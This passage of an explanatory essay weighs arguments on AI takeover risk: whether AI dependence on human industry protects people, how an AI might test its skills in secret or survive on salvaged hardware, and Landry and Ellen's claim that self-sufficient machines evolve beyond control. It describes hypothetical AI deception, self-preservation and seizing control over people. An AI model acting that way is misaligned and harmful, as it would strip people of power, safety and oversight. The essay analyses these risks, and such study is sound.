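Growth of this kind could not continue for long on Earth. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. If energy use doubled with output, six doublings would bring it to 1,280 terawatts, or 2.5 watts for every square metre of the planet. The warming effect would be comparable to that of human greenhouse-gas emissions today. After 13 doublings, industry would release more heat than the Earth absorbs from the sun. Solar power would add less heat, because much of the sunlight it uses would have warmed the ground anyway. Even so, yearly doubling would reach limits on heat and land within a decade or two unless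 much of the industry moved into space.

### Whether dependence would keep people safe

Some people find the dependence claim reassuring. If AI can't survive without people, they reason, it has a strong motive not to kill them. The research group AI Impacts published a version of this argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. AI needs power stations and chip factories, and those need people.
2. If an AI system killed everyone, it would therefore soon stop running.
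3. A system with long-term goals has to keep running to achieve them.
4. So such a system would not kill everyone unless it was confident that it could replace them.

AI Impacts adds that without practice, the system would be risking its future on untested skills. To be confident in them, it would have to test whether it could make chips and maintain a power grid, and people would notice these tests much more easily than they would notice deception.

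This is a reasonable argument about one kind of system at one time. To conclude that people are safe, we would also have to assume that AI will continue to depend on people, that it will recognise this dependence, and that the dependence will prevent it from taking control.

The first assumption conflicts with the incentives Cotra describes. An AI system wouldn't need to practise in secret if companies were paying to automate their factories and power stations, because its owners would organise the tests and welcome success. Yamakawa suggests that people might delay self-sustaining AI to keep their bargaining power, although he warns that this could create conflict with AI systems whose goals included survival. A delay would also require competing companies and countries to give up the profits from automation.

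Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, questions how much industry an AI would need. He imagines a world without people, in which an AI as capable as von Neumann runs on one chip with a solar panel and two remotely controlled robots. It could run another copy of itself with each chip and panel it salvages, and build more robots from salvaged parts. The stock of abandoned equipment might last for years, giving the AI time to learn how to make replacements. Someone who had argued that AI would lose power within weeks conceded that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

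Byrnes's example shows that AI might survive without a complete replacement for today's industry on the first day. But it assumes that a single chip can run a genius-level AI and that two robots can repair themselves and build others. The first assumption is within the range of estimates for the brain, but Lee doubts the second. If robots wear out faster than they can repair one another, a large supply of spare parts will not keep them running.

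The second assumption is that AI will recognise its dependence and care about it. A system might overestimate its own abilities. Or it might have no long-term goals, so its own survival might not matter to it. AI Impacts thinks such a system would have less reason to seek power, but accepts that people sometimes kill others and themselves, and that an AI could do something similar.

The third assumption is the weakest. Cotra points out that AI systems could take over and remain firmly in control while people still did essential physical work. Rulers have always depended on farmers for food, and many treated them brutally. Dependence gives people bargaining power only if they can refuse to work as a group. An AI that needed tens of millions of people in many countries would have to keep most of them willing or afraid, but one that needed only a few thousand could ignore everyone else. Cotra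 therefore thinks the number of people an AI needs matters more than whether that number has reached zero.

Even while people and machines need each other, that need protects people mainly from extinction, and much less from losing political power or being forced to work.

### Landry and Ellen's argument

The philosopher Forrest Landry thinks that self-sufficient machines would eventually destroy life even if their makers had given them good goals. Remmelt Ellen, in *The convergent dynamic we missed*, presents his argument under the name "substrate-needs convergence". In outline, it has five steps:

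1. Hardware wears out, so a self-sufficient system must keep making new parts, and its parts and software keep changing.
2. Some changes happen to affect the surroundings in ways that help the changed parts last or multiply.
3. Those parts become more common, as in natural selection, whether or not they serve the system's original goals.
4. No control system can predict and correct all such effects.
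5. Machines and living things need different conditions, so the surroundings gradually become unfit for life.

Ellen illustrates the last step with temperature. People need to stay near room temperature because their bodies run on continuous chemical reactions. Hardware is made of materials that hardly react under ordinary conditions, and manufacturing it takes extreme heat and harsh chemicals. Landry estimates that the whole process would take less than 500 years. Ellen gives reasons why it would be fast, such as that a new component takes less time to make than a new person, but these reasons don't yield a particular number of years.

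*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* defends the argument as plausible and worth discussing, without claiming that it is true. Readers and Ellen agreed there that the fourth step is the crux. To make it convincing, Landry and Ellen need to show both that some mistakes are inevitable and that these mistakes accumulate faster than the system can correct them.

Critics see no reason why machines that reproduce themselves must evolve by natural selection. Computers can copy data exactly, and many copies of a system could check one another and shut down any that had changed. Natural selection needs variation that persists from one generation to the next, so any error the checks removed couldn't spread. Engineers also keep some very complicated machines working with few failures.

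Ellen replies that such checks work for single bits but not for a whole automated economy, where the harmful change may be in the interactions among many parts that are each correct. The checks would also favour any changes they failed to detect. A defender of the argument cites a Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight, although the company and its regulator both had procedures that should have prevented it.

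The Boeing case shows that control systems fail, but also that people can respond, as regulators did by grounding and inspecting similar aircraft. Cancer is a closer comparison, because tumour cells evolve to escape the body's controls. Whales don't appear to get far more cancer than people, even though a whale has about a thousand times as many cells and can live at least as long. This suggests that evolution has given whales better controls, so more components don't have to mean less control.

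One reader asked for a proof of the fourth step. Ellen answered that Landry's reasoning used an unfamiliar formal language and that people would need a long time to understand it. Until other researchers can check that reasoning, the claim that control is impossible has little support.

Other objections concern the conclusion. A system that understood the danger could put most of its industry on planets where nobody lives, or train people to avoid building such machines and then shut itself down. Ellen considers these objections circular because they assume that the system would still share our goals when it had to act on them.

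The fifth step includes a simpler worry that doesn't depend on evolution. Machines can tolerate conditions that would kill people, so an industry that needed no people would have one less practical reason to keep the air breathable and the climate cool. At the growth rates Binder describes, waste heat alone could become dangerous within decades. Whether the machines stopped in time would depend on their goals and on whether anyone could still stop them.
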